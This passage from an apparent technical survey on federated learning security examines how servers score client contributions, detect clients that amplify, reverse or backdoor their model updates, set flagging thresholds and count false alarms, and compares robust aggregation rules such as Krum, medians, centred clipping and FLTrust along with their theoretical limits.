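The server can detect this by removing each client's own update from the mean and computing the similarity again. When the tenth client amplifies by ten, its score drops from 0.77 to 0.24, while the score of the honest client with (0.5, 0) drops only from 0.81 to 0.78. This takes little extra computation, because the server can subtract one update from the sum instead of adding up the others again.

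The honest client still scores only 0.78 because its reference contains the amplified update. If the server first rescales all the updates to the same length, the honest clients score at least 0.94 against the mean of the others, and the tenth client scores 0.24 whatever factor it amplifies by.

Because GDR and RFFL rescale the updates, amplification alone does not raise a client's score. With equal weights, the tenth client would score 0.34 in either system at any amplification factor, so including its own update adds only 0.10. A larger weight can raise the score more. If the tenth client had 30% of the total weight and the others shared the rest equally, the same update would score 0.57.

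This feedback usually works against a single unusual client, whose low score reduces its weight in the next round. It is more dangerous when a group of clients sends updates that point in the same direction. If six clients sent (0.1, 0.4) and four sent (0.5, 0), the six would score 0.87 and the four 0.68, and the new weights would widen the gap. Leaving each client's own update out of the reference would not prevent this, because the updates from the other five members of the group would remain.

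Xu and Lyu observed this kind of failure on MNIST. They trained five honest clients together with two, five or ten clients that relabelled one digit as another. In almost every case, the honest clients' reputations fell below the threshold, so RFFL removed them and left only malicious clients. The honest clients' models still performed well because those clients continued training alone.

RFFL did much better against two clients that multiplied their gradients by −100. The ten honest clients' models reached 92% to 94% accuracy, compared with 10% under FedAvg. As in the tests of Zeno++, rescaling cancelled the amplification, so this result shows only that RFFL can detect reversed gradients.

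Honest clients can also get low scores in these systems. Xu, Lyu and colleagues note that random variation in training sometimes makes an honest client's score negative. Xu and Lyu leave open how to distinguish clients that relabel one digit from honest clients with small or poor datasets. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) computes a measure of information from each client's gradient instead of comparing the gradient with the average. Its scores correlated with how well the clients' models performed when trained alone, but a client can train a good model alone and still amplify its update.

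### How the aggregation rule changes the scores

A server that changes its aggregation rule to protect the model may also change its clients' scores. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, using CIFAR-10 with five clients and repeating each experiment ten times. They compared five rules: FedAvg, Krum, Zeno, FedProx and FedNova. FedProx discourages local models from moving far from the global one, and FedNova corrects for differences in how long clients train. They scored the clients with GTG-Shapley and with ADP, which measures cosine similarity to the aggregate. They rescaled each set of scores to add up to 1, so an equal share is 0.2.

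One experiment had no attacker, but the labels were steadily less reliable from the first client, whose labels were all correct, to the fifth, whose labels were all assigned at random.

| Share of labels reassigned at random | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP score under FedAvg | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| ADP score under Krum | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
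| GTG-Shapley score under FedAvg | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| GTG-Shapley score under Krum | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

The ADP score fell as the labels got worse under FedAvg, but under Krum the two clients with the worst labels scored highest. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum had trouble choosing an update when nearly all the clients were noisy. A cosine score makes such a mistake worse, because Krum's aggregate is one client's update. The score then measures each client's similarity to the client Krum chose, and that client matches the aggregate perfectly.

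The other rules changed the ADP scores much less. Pejo and colleagues report an error of 0.17 between the scores under FedAvg and FedProx when the clients' data were most uneven. But the average scores they list for these two rules differ by at most 0.001, so the reported error can't be right for those scores. In the same setting, a client with 51% of the data had an ADP score of 0.556 under FedAvg. This may be because FedAvg weights clients by how much data they have, so this client's update made up about half of the aggregate.

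Robust aggregation can also make an attacker look harmless. When one client trained on wrong labels, GTG-Shapley gave it an average score of 0.192 under FedAvg but 0.210 under Zeno, slightly higher than any honest client's score. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Pejo and colleagues explain that the robust rules reduced the attacker's influence so much that its update no longer seemed harmful.

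In *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) measured how the choice of aggregation rule affects clients' payments. They ran more than 20,000 training runs without attackers, using eight aggregation rules, four image datasets and three or five clients. Changing the rule sometimes shifted a client's share by half of the total reward. Switching between FedAvg and another rule shifted it by up to 30% of the total reward.

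The measure of accuracy was how closely each client's share of the reward matched its share of the data. On CIFAR-10, with very unequal datasets and two local passes through the data, the worst-treated client's share was off by an average of 13 percentage points under FedAvg and 36 under Krum. When the datasets were nearly equal in size, rewarding every client equally was more accurate than Shapley values under any of the aggregation rules. Dataset size is a reasonable standard in these experiments because all the clients were honest and had similar data, but it would be a poor one for clients that have rare labels or misreport their dataset size.

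A server can reduce this instability by choosing one scoring rule before training and keeping it, even if it updates the model with a different rule. For example, it could update the model with Krum and compute Shapley values from the plain mean of the same updates. Using Krum would still change how the model develops, and therefore the clients' later updates. Geimer, Fiz and State recommend testing how stable the scores are before switching to a new rule.

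### Random differences between runs

Scores also change when the server repeats training with the same rule. In the experiment with random labels, the client with correct labels had an average GTG-Shapley score of 0.203 under FedAvg, with a standard deviation of 0.031 over ten runs. The client with 75% random labels averaged 0.218, with a standard deviation of 0.030. A single run could easily rank either client higher, and a deployed system usually trains only once.

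Such variation can look like an effect of the aggregation rule. In the setting with the most uneven data, the client with 51% of the data had the lowest GTG-Shapley score under FedAvg, 0.187, and the highest under FedProx, 0.215. The score's standard deviation was 0.030 in both cases, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of scores.

Rankings are least reliable when the clients are alike. *TRIP-Shapley* (Anada, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) compared several scoring methods with Shapley values computed by repeating the whole training process for each coalition of clients. When eight clients had equal amounts of similar data, the rank correlation for GTG-Shapley was −0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on Fashion-MNIST. These figures come from single runs, and when all the true contributions are nearly equal, tiny changes can reorder them. A server should therefore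 attach little meaning to which of several similar clients ranks last.

Averaging each client's share of the reward over more training runs makes it less noisy. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) repeats the whole training process 30 times, picking one of five aggregation rules at random in each round, and averages the shares. Their standard deviation was at least four times smaller than when averaging over eight runs, each with a different fixed rule.

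The gain in accuracy was smaller. In the averages listed for 36 settings, the distance between the reward shares and the data shares fell by a median of about 11%. It fell by more than a third in only three settings, although according to the abstract it did so in half of all scenarios. Thirty training runs may be practical for a few companies dividing a large payment, but not for a network of phones. Averaging also can't correct an error that occurs in every run, such as one caused by a label missing from the validation data.

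With five clients, the server can compute exact Shapley values for a round because there are only 32 coalitions. This avoids the randomness of sampling client orders, as it would with any small number of clients. The server can also look at a client's scores over many rounds before acting on them. It can then use the variation between rounds and runs to judge how low a score must be to count as unusual, and set its alarm threshold accordingly.

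### Deliberately raised scores

A client can also raise its score on purpose without making the model worse. Xu and colleagues found in *ACE* that clients with poor data could get high scores from five contribution measures while the global model stayed accurate. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a single participant could substantially raise its measured contribution without reducing accuracy.

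Monitoring the model's performance is more useful when a client tries to lower a competitor's score. Pejo and colleagues found that repeated attempts eventually made the global loss grow without limit, which a server would easily notice.

Clients that compute scores themselves can also report false ones. Clients may compute the scores in peer-to-peer federated learning, where they exchange models directly with their neighbours rather than through a central server. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that clients would also have to compute their own leave-one-out scores when encryption hides individual updates from a server, and that selfish clients could manipulate these scores.

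TRIP-Shapley is a peer-to-peer scoring system with two checks against false reports. In each round, every client computes Shapley values for itself and the neighbours that sent it models. To do this, it needs each neighbour's model from before and after that neighbour's local training. The client then sends the values to a coordinator, which never receives any models.

The first check guards against clients that send a falsely poor "before" model to make their training look more useful. Each recipient tests its neighbours' "before" models on a shared test dataset. If a neighbour's model is less accurate than the recipient's own by more than a set margin, the recipient uses its own instead.

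The second check compares reports about the same client. If several neighbours give a client about 0.1 and the client gives itself 0.6, its own report is probably false. The coordinator models all the reported values as

reported value = client's true contribution + false addition + small random error

The coordinator estimates the contributions and the false additions together, with a penalty that keeps most of the estimated additions at zero. If a client's set of reports is too far from the estimates, the coordinator flags the reports and replaces them with the estimates.

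Anada and colleagues tested the checks with 25 clients on CIFAR-10. They measured inflation as the malicious clients' total score with manipulation divided by their total score without it. When the clients had similar data, inflation reached 4.02 without the checks and stayed below 2.22 with them. When the data were very uneven, inflation reached 158.9 without the checks, and the checks again reduced it sharply. The checks limited the gain from false reports but did not always eliminate it.

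The second check made no mistakes when each malicious client raised only its own score. When three, five or seven malicious clients raised one another's scores, the coordinator detected all of them but also flagged an average of seven, six and seven honest clients per round, respectively (30% to 39% of all honest clients). With three malicious clients, about 70% of the flagged clients were honest.

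The coordinator only replaces the flagged reports, so a false alarm does not exclude an honest client. A false alarm may still change what honest clients earn, and Anada and colleagues did not measure by how much. If the coordinator expelled every flagged client instead, it would lose about a third of the honest clients in the first round. Each experiment was run only once, and the attackers did not adapt to the checks.

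TRIP-Shapley also assumes that the coordinator is honest, that most clients in every neighbourhood are honest, and that no client tampers with its trained model. Its checks can therefore detect a client that lies about its score, but detecting one that earns a high score by amplifying its update requires a different test, such as a norm check.

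## Setting a threshold and testing the detector

Norm checks and contribution scores both need a cut-off. If the server sets it too low, it flags honest clients, but if the cut-off is too high, clients can amplify their updates up to that limit without being flagged.

### From a score to a flag

The simplest cut-off is a fixed number based on rounds the server believes to be clean. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami et al., 2026) sets one for a simulated network of ten oilfield sites that train a shared model to detect cyber attacks. The servers compute their own update from a small clean dataset and compare its norm with the norm of each site's update. Over six clean rounds, the typical honest update had 1.22 times the norm of the servers' update, and the largest had 2.07 times. The limit is 3.5 times the servers' norm, so a site with typical updates could amplify them about 2.9 times and still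 pass. A limit of 1.5 left much less room for amplification but rejected 43.5% of honest updates, mostly from sites with unusual traffic.

Six rounds with ten sites provide only 60 updates. Even if none of them exceeds the limit, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a server needs about 300 honest updates with no false alarms. It needs more if the updates come from only a few clients, because one client's updates tend to resemble one another.

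Outlier tests based on the median and the MAD adapt to each round. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a detector built to trace attacks back to clients, flags values more than 2.5 × 1.48 × MAD from the median. If honest values follow a bell curve, about 1.2% of them lie that far out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues say that a client beyond this cut-off has a 99.38% probability of being malicious, but that figure is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The probability that a flagged client is malicious also depends on how many clients are malicious, and it is zero if none are.

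Real false-alarm rates can be much higher than the bell curve predicts. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes FedMAST, a backdoor detector that uses a multiple of 3 instead of 2.5 and normally requires two of three scores to exceed their cut-offs. FedMAST still rejected 4% to 24% of honest updates, depending on the attack. One likely reason is an extra rule that flags clients above the 85th percentile of a separate score. This rule can flag up to 15% of clients even when all of them are honest.

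A server can also use clustering to divide the clients into a normal and a suspicious group. The common k-means method always finds two groups when set to find two, so it flags some clients in every round, even if all are honest. *FLDetector* (2022) avoids this with the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the scores cluster with how tightly random scores would. The server splits the clients only if the scores form more than one group.

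### Choosing a response

The server has to deal with a suspicious update immediately, because one amplified update can plant a backdoor, but it can take longer to decide what to do about the client. The table combines the update's norm with its cosine similarity to the direction that lowers the validation loss. "Large" means above the round's norm limit, and "opposed" means the cosine is clearly below zero.

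| Size and direction | Example | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and aligned | (5, 0) | Amplification, or honest training with more steps or a higher learning rate | Clip the update and keep it. If this recurs, check the client's training settings. |
| Large and opposed | (−5, 0) | A reversed and amplified update, or a software fault | Exclude the update from the round and hold the client for review. |
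| Ordinary and opposed | (−0.5, 0) | A reversed update, wrong labels or rare labels | Reduce the update's weight and score it on each label separately. |
| Ordinary and aligned | (0.5, 0.1) | Honest training, slight amplification or a well-hidden backdoor | Accept the update. |

The tenth client's amplified update, (1, 4), has a cosine of 0.24, so the server would clip it. The honest client with a rare label, which sent (−0.1, 0.5), has a cosine of −0.20 when the validation data lack that label. With a cut-off of −0.3, the server would accept this client and still catch the reversed update, whose cosine is −1. Aljumaily and colleagues also allow a cut-off below zero so that the servers can accept honest sites with unusual data.

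Reducing a client's weight does less harm than excluding it if the client turns out to be honest. *FLARE* (2025) reduces a client's weight continuously as suspicion increases, which preserves some of the information from clients with rare labels. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) keeps a flagged client's weight low for several rounds, so an attacker can't regain its full influence by behaving well for one round.

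Excluding a client should require stronger evidence. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that a wrongly accused client may lose its reputation, place in future projects and payments. It recommends that developers compare the harm of excluding a legitimate client with the risk from an undetected attacker. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) proposes running the full detector only in rounds that show signs of an attack, since defences that interfere in every round penalise honest clients even when nobody is attacking. A norm check could serve as the first stage because it takes little computation.

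### How false alarms add up

Suppose a system has 100 clients, 95 of them honest, and samples ten in each of 100 rounds. The server makes 1,000 checks, about 950 of them on honest clients. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest updates, it raises about 9.5 false alarms. Each client is checked ten times on average, and an honest client checked ten times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, chance of at least one false alarm. A server that expelled every client after its first flag would expel about nine honest clients.

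Requiring repeated flags reduces this number but delays detection. The values in the table hold if each check is independent and the detector flags 80% of amplified updates.

| Flags required | Chance of accusing an honest client in ten checks | Expected number of honest clients accused | Average number of rounds until an amplifying client is accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0.43% | 0.4 | 25 |
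| 3 | 0.011% | 0.01 | 37.5 |

The delay is long because the server samples each client only once every ten rounds on average. The long delay is another reason to clip a large update as soon as it arrives, even if the server waits for more flags before classifying the client as amplifying its gradients.

The share of flags that are correct depends on the number of attackers, even when the detector's detection and false-positive rates stay the same. With five malicious clients, the server checks them about 50 times and raises 40 correct flags, which make up 81% of all flags. With one malicious client, it raises 8 correct flags and 9.9 false ones, so 45% are correct.

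Running several tests on each update raises the chance of a false alarm, as checking a client repeatedly does. If the server checks the norms of ten layers, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each, it may flag almost 10% of honest updates. It should therefore set the cut-offs so that the combined false-alarm rate stays within the intended limit.

The figures for repeated flags are too optimistic, because checks on the same client are not independent. An honest client with unusual data still has that data at the next check. Suppose the server flags two of the 95 honest clients in 40% of their checks and the other 93 in only 0.16%. The average is still 1%, but each of the two has a 95% chance of at least two flags in ten checks, and an 83% chance of at least three. If the server required three flags, it would still accuse one or two honest clients, compared with 0.01 in the table.

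Subramanian and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, which also had 100 clients and sampled ten per round. Five clients accounted for 33% of the false alarms but 6.5% of the checks on honest clients. FedMAST rejected 69% of these clients' updates, compared with 13.5% of honest updates overall. At a rate of 69%, ten checks almost always produce at least three flags. In one of the attacks, the clients rejected most often had about the same mix of labels as everyone else, so the server could not have predicted their rejection from the labels.

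Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the detector separately for each client. This would help honest clients whose updates are always unusual, but a client that amplifies from the first round would also look normal, because its baseline would include the amplification. When a client is flagged repeatedly, it is better to look for a different kind of evidence, for example by scoring its update on each label or asking it to repeat the round with prescribed settings.

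### Detectors that use a client's history

*FLDetector* tests whether a client's updates are consistent from one round to the next. An honest client's update changes in a predictable way as the global model moves. With the Hessian H from the gradient attribution score, the prediction is approximately

predicted update = client's previous update − H × change in the global model

Here H also includes the clients' step size. The server estimates H from earlier rounds and uses the same estimate for every client. It then measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual updates, and averages each client's distances over ten rounds. If the averages form more than one group, the server flags the clients in the group with the larger averages. Detection starts at round 50.

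The ten-client example shows how this can detect amplification. Suppose each client's training moves halfway to the model that best fits its own data, so H is 0.5. The tenth client multiplies its update by ten, and the global model moves from (0, 0) to (0.55, 0.4). For an honest client that sent (0.5, 0), the server predicts (0.225, −0.2) in the next round, and the client sends exactly that. For the tenth client, which sent (1, 4), the server predicts (0.725, 3.8). That client's training now produces (−0.175, 0.2), but the client sends ten times that, (−1.75, 2), which is 3.06 away from the prediction.

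The distance for a client that always amplifies by c is (c − 1) × 0.5 × the distance the model moved. The client's distance is therefore small when the model barely moves, which is likely late in training or when the server clips updates. The norm of the amplified update gives more direct evidence. *FLDetector* tested a variant that scored clients only by their update norms. Against attackers that amplified by a factor of 100, this variant did better than the full method under FedAvg on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

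Using the same H for every client also makes the predictions less accurate. *FedRecover* (2022) found that, with a shared H, a model rebuilt from predicted updates could be little better than random guessing. A detector can tolerate larger errors because it only has to separate malicious clients' distances from those of honest clients.

MUD-HoG, which Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, introduced, keeps two summaries of each client. The short history is the mean of the client's last three updates, and the long history is the sum of all of them. The server then works in four steps:

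1. It flags clients whose short history points away from the median client's, to catch reversed updates.
2. It clusters the remaining short histories by distance, to find clients that add noise.
3. It splits the long histories into two groups and flags the smaller one, to find clients with deliberately wrong labels.
4. It looks for honest clients with poor data among the rest and halves their weight instead of excluding them.

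Gupta and colleagues treat a client as malicious only after it is flagged in two consecutive rounds. But a single odd update from an honest client could still produce two flags in a row, because consecutive short histories share two of their three updates. If a client sends one update that is ten times too long, its short history will be about four times too long for three rounds. Step 3 finds a smaller group even when there are no attackers.

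In the experiments, all 40 clients took part in each of the 40 training rounds. When 27.5% of the clients were malicious, in round 4, the earliest round possible, MUD-HoG detected those that reversed their updates or added noise. It didn't detect clients that relabelled one class of images until round 5 or 6. The clients that reversed their updates did not enlarge them, so these results don't measure how well MUD-HoG detects amplification.

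FLTracer compares each client with the others and with its own history. It tests the signs of an update's entries, how the entries rank among those of the other clients, and the final layer. To find backdoors, it also compares the filters that an image model uses to recognise features. If a client's filters differ from the others', the server checks whether they have changed abruptly since earlier rounds. It predicts the normal change with a Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity. This check protects honest clients whose data are unusual but stable. Zhang and colleagues accept that the server will sometimes exclude an honest client whose data change suddenly.

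| Average result (%) | Malicious updates detected | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FLTracer, attacks that damage the model | 95.2 | 3.0 |
| DnC, attacks that damage the model | 74.2 | 22.7 |
| FLTracer, backdoors | 99.1 | 2.3 |
| DnC, backdoors | 85.9 | 18.3 |

DnC, the strongest of the rival detectors on these measures, detects only outliers within a round. FLTracer's false-alarm rate of 2.3% would give an honest client about a 21% chance of at least one flag in ten independent checks. A false flag has limited consequences because the client can take part again in the next round. The backdoor attacks began in round 200, after a long period of normal training, so the results do not show how well the history check works against a client that attacks from the start. Zhang and colleagues left out their results for updates amplified ten times because almost every detector caught them.

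*MONZA* (Veiga, Morais and colleagues, 2026) uses history mainly to decide on a penalty. It scores each client by its average cosine similarity to the other clients and flags scores more than one standard deviation below the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would flag 16% of clients even without an attack. Amplification does not change these scores. However, when all the similarities are almost equal, MONZA compares squared norms instead, which could reveal an amplified update.

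The server quarantines a client for two rounds the first time it is flagged and doubles the quarantine each time after that. This keeps persistent attackers out, but it is hard on an honest client whose data is permanently unusual. If the server flagged such a client every time it returned, five false alarms would exclude it for a total of 62 rounds. Veiga and colleagues tested clients that sent zeros, shuffled layers, random values or updates trained on wrong labels, but none that amplified their updates.

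### A test plan

Published tests often use amplification factors of 10, 30 or 100, which a plain norm check would also detect. A more useful test starts with honest clients and varies one condition at a time:

- **Amplification factor.** Multiply honest, reversed and backdoor updates by 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 100. An honest update with a factor of 1 is the control, so any flag on it is a false alarm. Include an attacker that knows the cut-off and stays just below it.
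- **Malicious share.** Test with no malicious clients, with one, and with 10% to 40%.
- **Data skew.** Start with similar data at every client and make the data steadily more uneven, up to one label per client.
- **Local steps.** Let honest clients take different numbers of steps, and repeat the test with more steps for everyone.
- **Honest clients with large updates.** Include clients with rare labels, more data or a higher learning rate, and report their false alarms separately.
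- **Timing.** Start some attacks in the first round and others late in training, and let some clients amplify only occasionally.

Detectors can fail when few clients are malicious or when many are. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) compared several detectors on a dataset of social media posts. When few clients were malicious, SafeFL found fewer than 70% of them in most attacks. Lomar was perfect against four kinds of attack, but in a fifth it found fewer than 60% of the malicious clients when 40% of all clients were malicious.

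Testing a detector on clients with similar data makes a threshold look easier to choose than it is. In *MURIM* (2025), which screens clients by reliability, none of the thresholds removed honest clients when the data were similar. With non-IID data, tightening the threshold removed more unreliable clients at first, but then it began to remove honest ones, and accuracy fell. In one test with mildly uneven data, FLTracer caught every malicious update and flagged no honest ones. When each client had data from only one label, it caught 94% of malicious updates and flagged 7.7% of honest ones.

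The type of attack also affects which honest clients the server flags. *FUSE* (2026) found that on CIFAR-10, the fifth of honest clients whose data the global model fitted worst accounted for about a quarter of the honest updates that the system rejected. Attacks that only changed the magnitude of updates never caused it to reject these clients' updates. The false alarms came mainly from attacks designed to resemble honest updates. A test with only heavily amplified updates would therefore underestimate false alarms.

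The final results should come from data and training runs not used to build or tune the detector. A server that scores updates and measures damage on the same validation data will miss any damage those data do not reveal. It should choose the cut-off on some simulated runs and report results on others, with different clients and random seeds. Aljumaily and colleagues chose their norm limit using the first of the ten seeds on which they later evaluated it. This probably made little difference because the limit was well above every honest norm, but it could matter for a tighter limit.

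### What to report

Five measurements show different ways in which a detector can fail:

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of malicious clients or updates that the server flags.
- **False alarms per honest client** should include the distribution as well as the average, because a few clients may receive most of the flags.
- **Rounds until detection** should count from the client's first amplified update.
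- **Damage before detection** is the increase in loss or backdoor success compared with a run without the attack, using the same random seed.

In the earlier example with five malicious clients, precision is 81%, recall per update is 80%, and the average honest client receives 0.1 false alarms. Recall per client would be nearly 100%, since a malicious client checked ten times would almost certainly be flagged at least once. A report should state whether it counts updates or clients. If the system reduces clients' weights instead of flagging them, the report also has to define what counts as detection. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* counts a client as flagged if its weight is at or below a small threshold.

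The names of these measurements can be misleading. Gupta and colleagues report precision and recall for how well the final model recognises certain classes of images, not for how well MUD-HoG identifies clients. Their detection ratio counts the rounds in which the server correctly identifies each malicious client. It combines recall with speed but ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every client would score just as well.

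High recall can also hide early damage. In one test, FedMAST started with no record of earlier rounds and accepted the malicious updates in its first two rounds. It then rejected all 98 that followed, for a recall of 98%, but an attacker that needs only one round to plant a backdoor might already have succeeded.

Many papers judge a detector by the final model's accuracy, but this can stay high when the detector misses an attack. Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST and the trimmed mean, a robust aggregation rule that drops extreme values, against a backdoor attack that amplifies updates. Accuracy on ordinary images was 94.6% with FedMAST and 94.7% with the trimmed mean, but the backdoor worked on 2.6% of triggered images with FedMAST and 85.7% with the trimmed mean.

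Accuracy can also stay high when the server rejects many honest clients, because the remaining clients often have similar data. In one of FedMAST's tests, the server rejected 83% of the updates from five honest clients, yet accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. In the oilfield study, the norm limit of 1.5 rejected 43.5% of honest updates but hardly changed how well the final model detected network attacks.

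On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, MONZA's accuracy was within three percentage points of training without an attack, but the paper reports a false positive rate of 36.8%. It first defines this rate as the share of malicious clients that the server accepts, then later describes it as honest clients being rejected. Either would be a serious failure, and the accuracy does not show which occurred.

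Good accuracy may also have little to do with the detector. FLTracer missed a quarter of the malicious updates in one test of an attack that used wrong labels, but accuracy fell by only 2.2 percentage points because the attack was weak. A test should therefore include a run that uses clipping alone. If the model is just as accurate in that run, the only reason to add the detector is to identify malicious clients, and it has to be judged on precision and recall.

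## Robust aggregation rules compared with detection

Robust aggregation rules, which replace the mean with a formula whose result a minority of clients cannot shift very far, protect the model without deciding who is malicious. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such rules from detectors, which filter out suspicious updates before the server aggregates the rest. The boundary varies between papers: *FAROS* counts Multi-Krum and FLTrust as detectors, while most other papers list both among the robust rules.

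### Seven rules and one very large update

In the formulas below, n is the number of clients in the round and f is the assumed number of malicious clients.

Krum scores each update by its distance from its closest neighbours:

Krum score of client i = sum of ‖update i − update j‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to update i

With Krum, the server adds only the update with the lowest score to the model. In the ten-client example with f = 1, each score is the sum of seven squared distances. The three updates of (0.5, 0) each score 0.05, the other honest updates each score 0.11, and the amplified update, (1, 4), scores 112, so Krum picks (0.5, 0). Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. If it keeps nine, it averages the nine honest ones.

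The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, dropping the f lowest and f highest values and averaging the rest. For the second parameter in the example, it drops the 4 and one of the honest clients' −0.1 values, and the remaining eight values average 0.0125.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

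geometric median = the v that minimises ‖update 1 − v‖ + … + ‖update n − v‖

Because the distances are not squared, an update pulls on the result equally hard whether it is one unit away or a thousand. Here three clients sent exactly (0.5, 0), so one outlier cannot move the minimum away from that point.

Centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from v, the aggregate of the previous round:

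new aggregate = v + the mean of (update i − v) × min(1, τ / ‖update i − v‖)

Suppose v is (0.5, 0) and the limit τ is 0.1. The honest updates all lie within 0.1 of v. The amplified update lies 4.03 from v, so the server shortens that difference to 0.1. The client therefore moves the aggregate by 0.01, whatever amplification factor it chose. In the original design, clients send running averages of their gradients, which vary less than single gradients.

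FLTrust relies on a small clean dataset. The server trains on it to produce its own update, g₀, and then uses two formulas:

trust score of client i = cosine similarity between update i and g₀, or 0 if the similarity is negative

aggregate = mean of the updates, each rescaled to the length of g₀ and weighted by its trust score

If g₀ is (0.5, 0), the tenth client has a trust score of 0.24 and a weight of 2.7%, with or without amplification.

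The table shows each rule applied to the amplified round. The limits on malicious clients follow the conditions that Zhang and colleagues list in their *SoK* benchmark.

| Rule | Most malicious clients among ten | Aggregate | Loss after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0 | (0.55, 0.4) | 0.181 |
| Krum | 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping nine | 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 |
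| Trimmed mean, one value at each end | 4 if it trims four | (0.5, 0.0125) | 0.125 |
| Geometric median | 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 |
| Centred clipping | 4 | (0.501, 0.010) | 0.124 |
| FLTrust | No fixed limit | (0.484, 0.013) | 0.133 |

All seven rules remove nearly all of the damage. Krum, Multi-Krum, the two medians and the trimmed mean would return the same aggregate if the tenth client sent its unamplified update, (0.1, 0.4). They ignore the client because its update differs from the others, whether or not the client amplifies it.

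### Why half the clients is the limit

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure the strength of a rule by a coefficient, κ. A rule has coefficient κ against f malicious clients if, for every possible set of updates and every group of n − f clients,

‖aggregate − mean of the group‖² ≤ κ × average squared distance of the group's updates from their mean

The condition covers every group because any of them could be the honest one. A smaller κ means the aggregate stays closer to the honest mean.

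No rule can meet this condition when half the clients are malicious. Suppose five clients send (0.5, 0) and five send (−0.5, 0). Either group could be the honest one. The updates within each group are identical, so the right-hand side is zero for both groups, and the aggregate would have to equal both (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). The server can't tell which group is honest from the updates alone, but it could with a validation gradient.

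A similar argument limits how well a rule can do against a single malicious client. Suppose nine of ten clients send 0 for some parameter and one sends 1. If the nine are honest, they all agree, so the aggregate has to be 0. But the lone client may be honest and one of the nine malicious. The honest mean is then 1/9, and the aggregate, still 0, is off by 1/9. With these numbers, the condition requires κ ≥ 1/8. The general bound is κ ≥ f / (n − 2f), which rises to 2 when four of ten clients are malicious.

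The lone client in this argument could be the only one with examples of a rare label. No rule that uses only the updates can guarantee that it will both resist one arbitrary client and learn from one honest client who differs from everyone else.

### The error that non-IID data leaves

The same problem limits the final model. Let G² be an upper bound on the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean. *Fixing by Mixing* cites an earlier theorem that no algorithm can guarantee a final error below some constant times (f/n) × G², however many rounds it trains. The error is the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which is zero at the best model.

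A fixed G does not exist even for some simple regression problems, where honest gradients move further apart as the model moves away from its best value. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore use a looser assumption:

average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean ≤ G² + B² × ‖mean honest gradient‖²

Under this assumption, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless the malicious share is below 1 / (2 + B²). That is one half when B is zero, one third when B² is 1 and one fifth when B² is 3, so in the last case two malicious clients out of ten are already too many. Below the limit, the worst-case loss still exceeds its minimum by at least

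f × G² / (8μ × (n − (2 + B²) × f))

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. The theorem covers smooth, bowl-shaped losses.

The proof uses three groups of clients. One group of f clients pulls the model towards a distant point, a second group of f pulls it equally hard towards zero, and the rest pull weakly towards zero. The server receives the same messages whether the first or the second group is malicious, so any model it produces is far from the best one in at least one case. When the malicious share reaches 1 / (2 + B²), the remaining clients' pull can be arbitrarily weak, which allows the distant point to be arbitrarily far away and makes the error unbounded.

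The newest bounds replace the assumed constants with measurable ones. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, calculate how much honest clients' gradients differ when each client fits a regression to fresh data in every round. For linear regression, B² is inversely proportional to the number of fresh examples per client, so with enough data the server can tolerate any malicious minority. More data also reduces the error from noisy labels. If the clients' true models differ, the error from that difference, multiplied by κ, remains however much data they have. The result assumes a squared loss, standardised inputs and one gradient per client per round, so it does not carry over directly to a classifier trained with FedAvg.

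### The cost when nobody attacks

For Krum and the trimmed mean, the server has to guess f. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that guessing too low can make the error arbitrarily large. Suppose a second client in the example sends (1, 4) instead of (0.5, 0), but the server still trims only one value at each end. One of the two 4s remains, the aggregate becomes (0.56, 0.51), and the loss after the round is 0.227. A larger amplification factor would raise the loss further.

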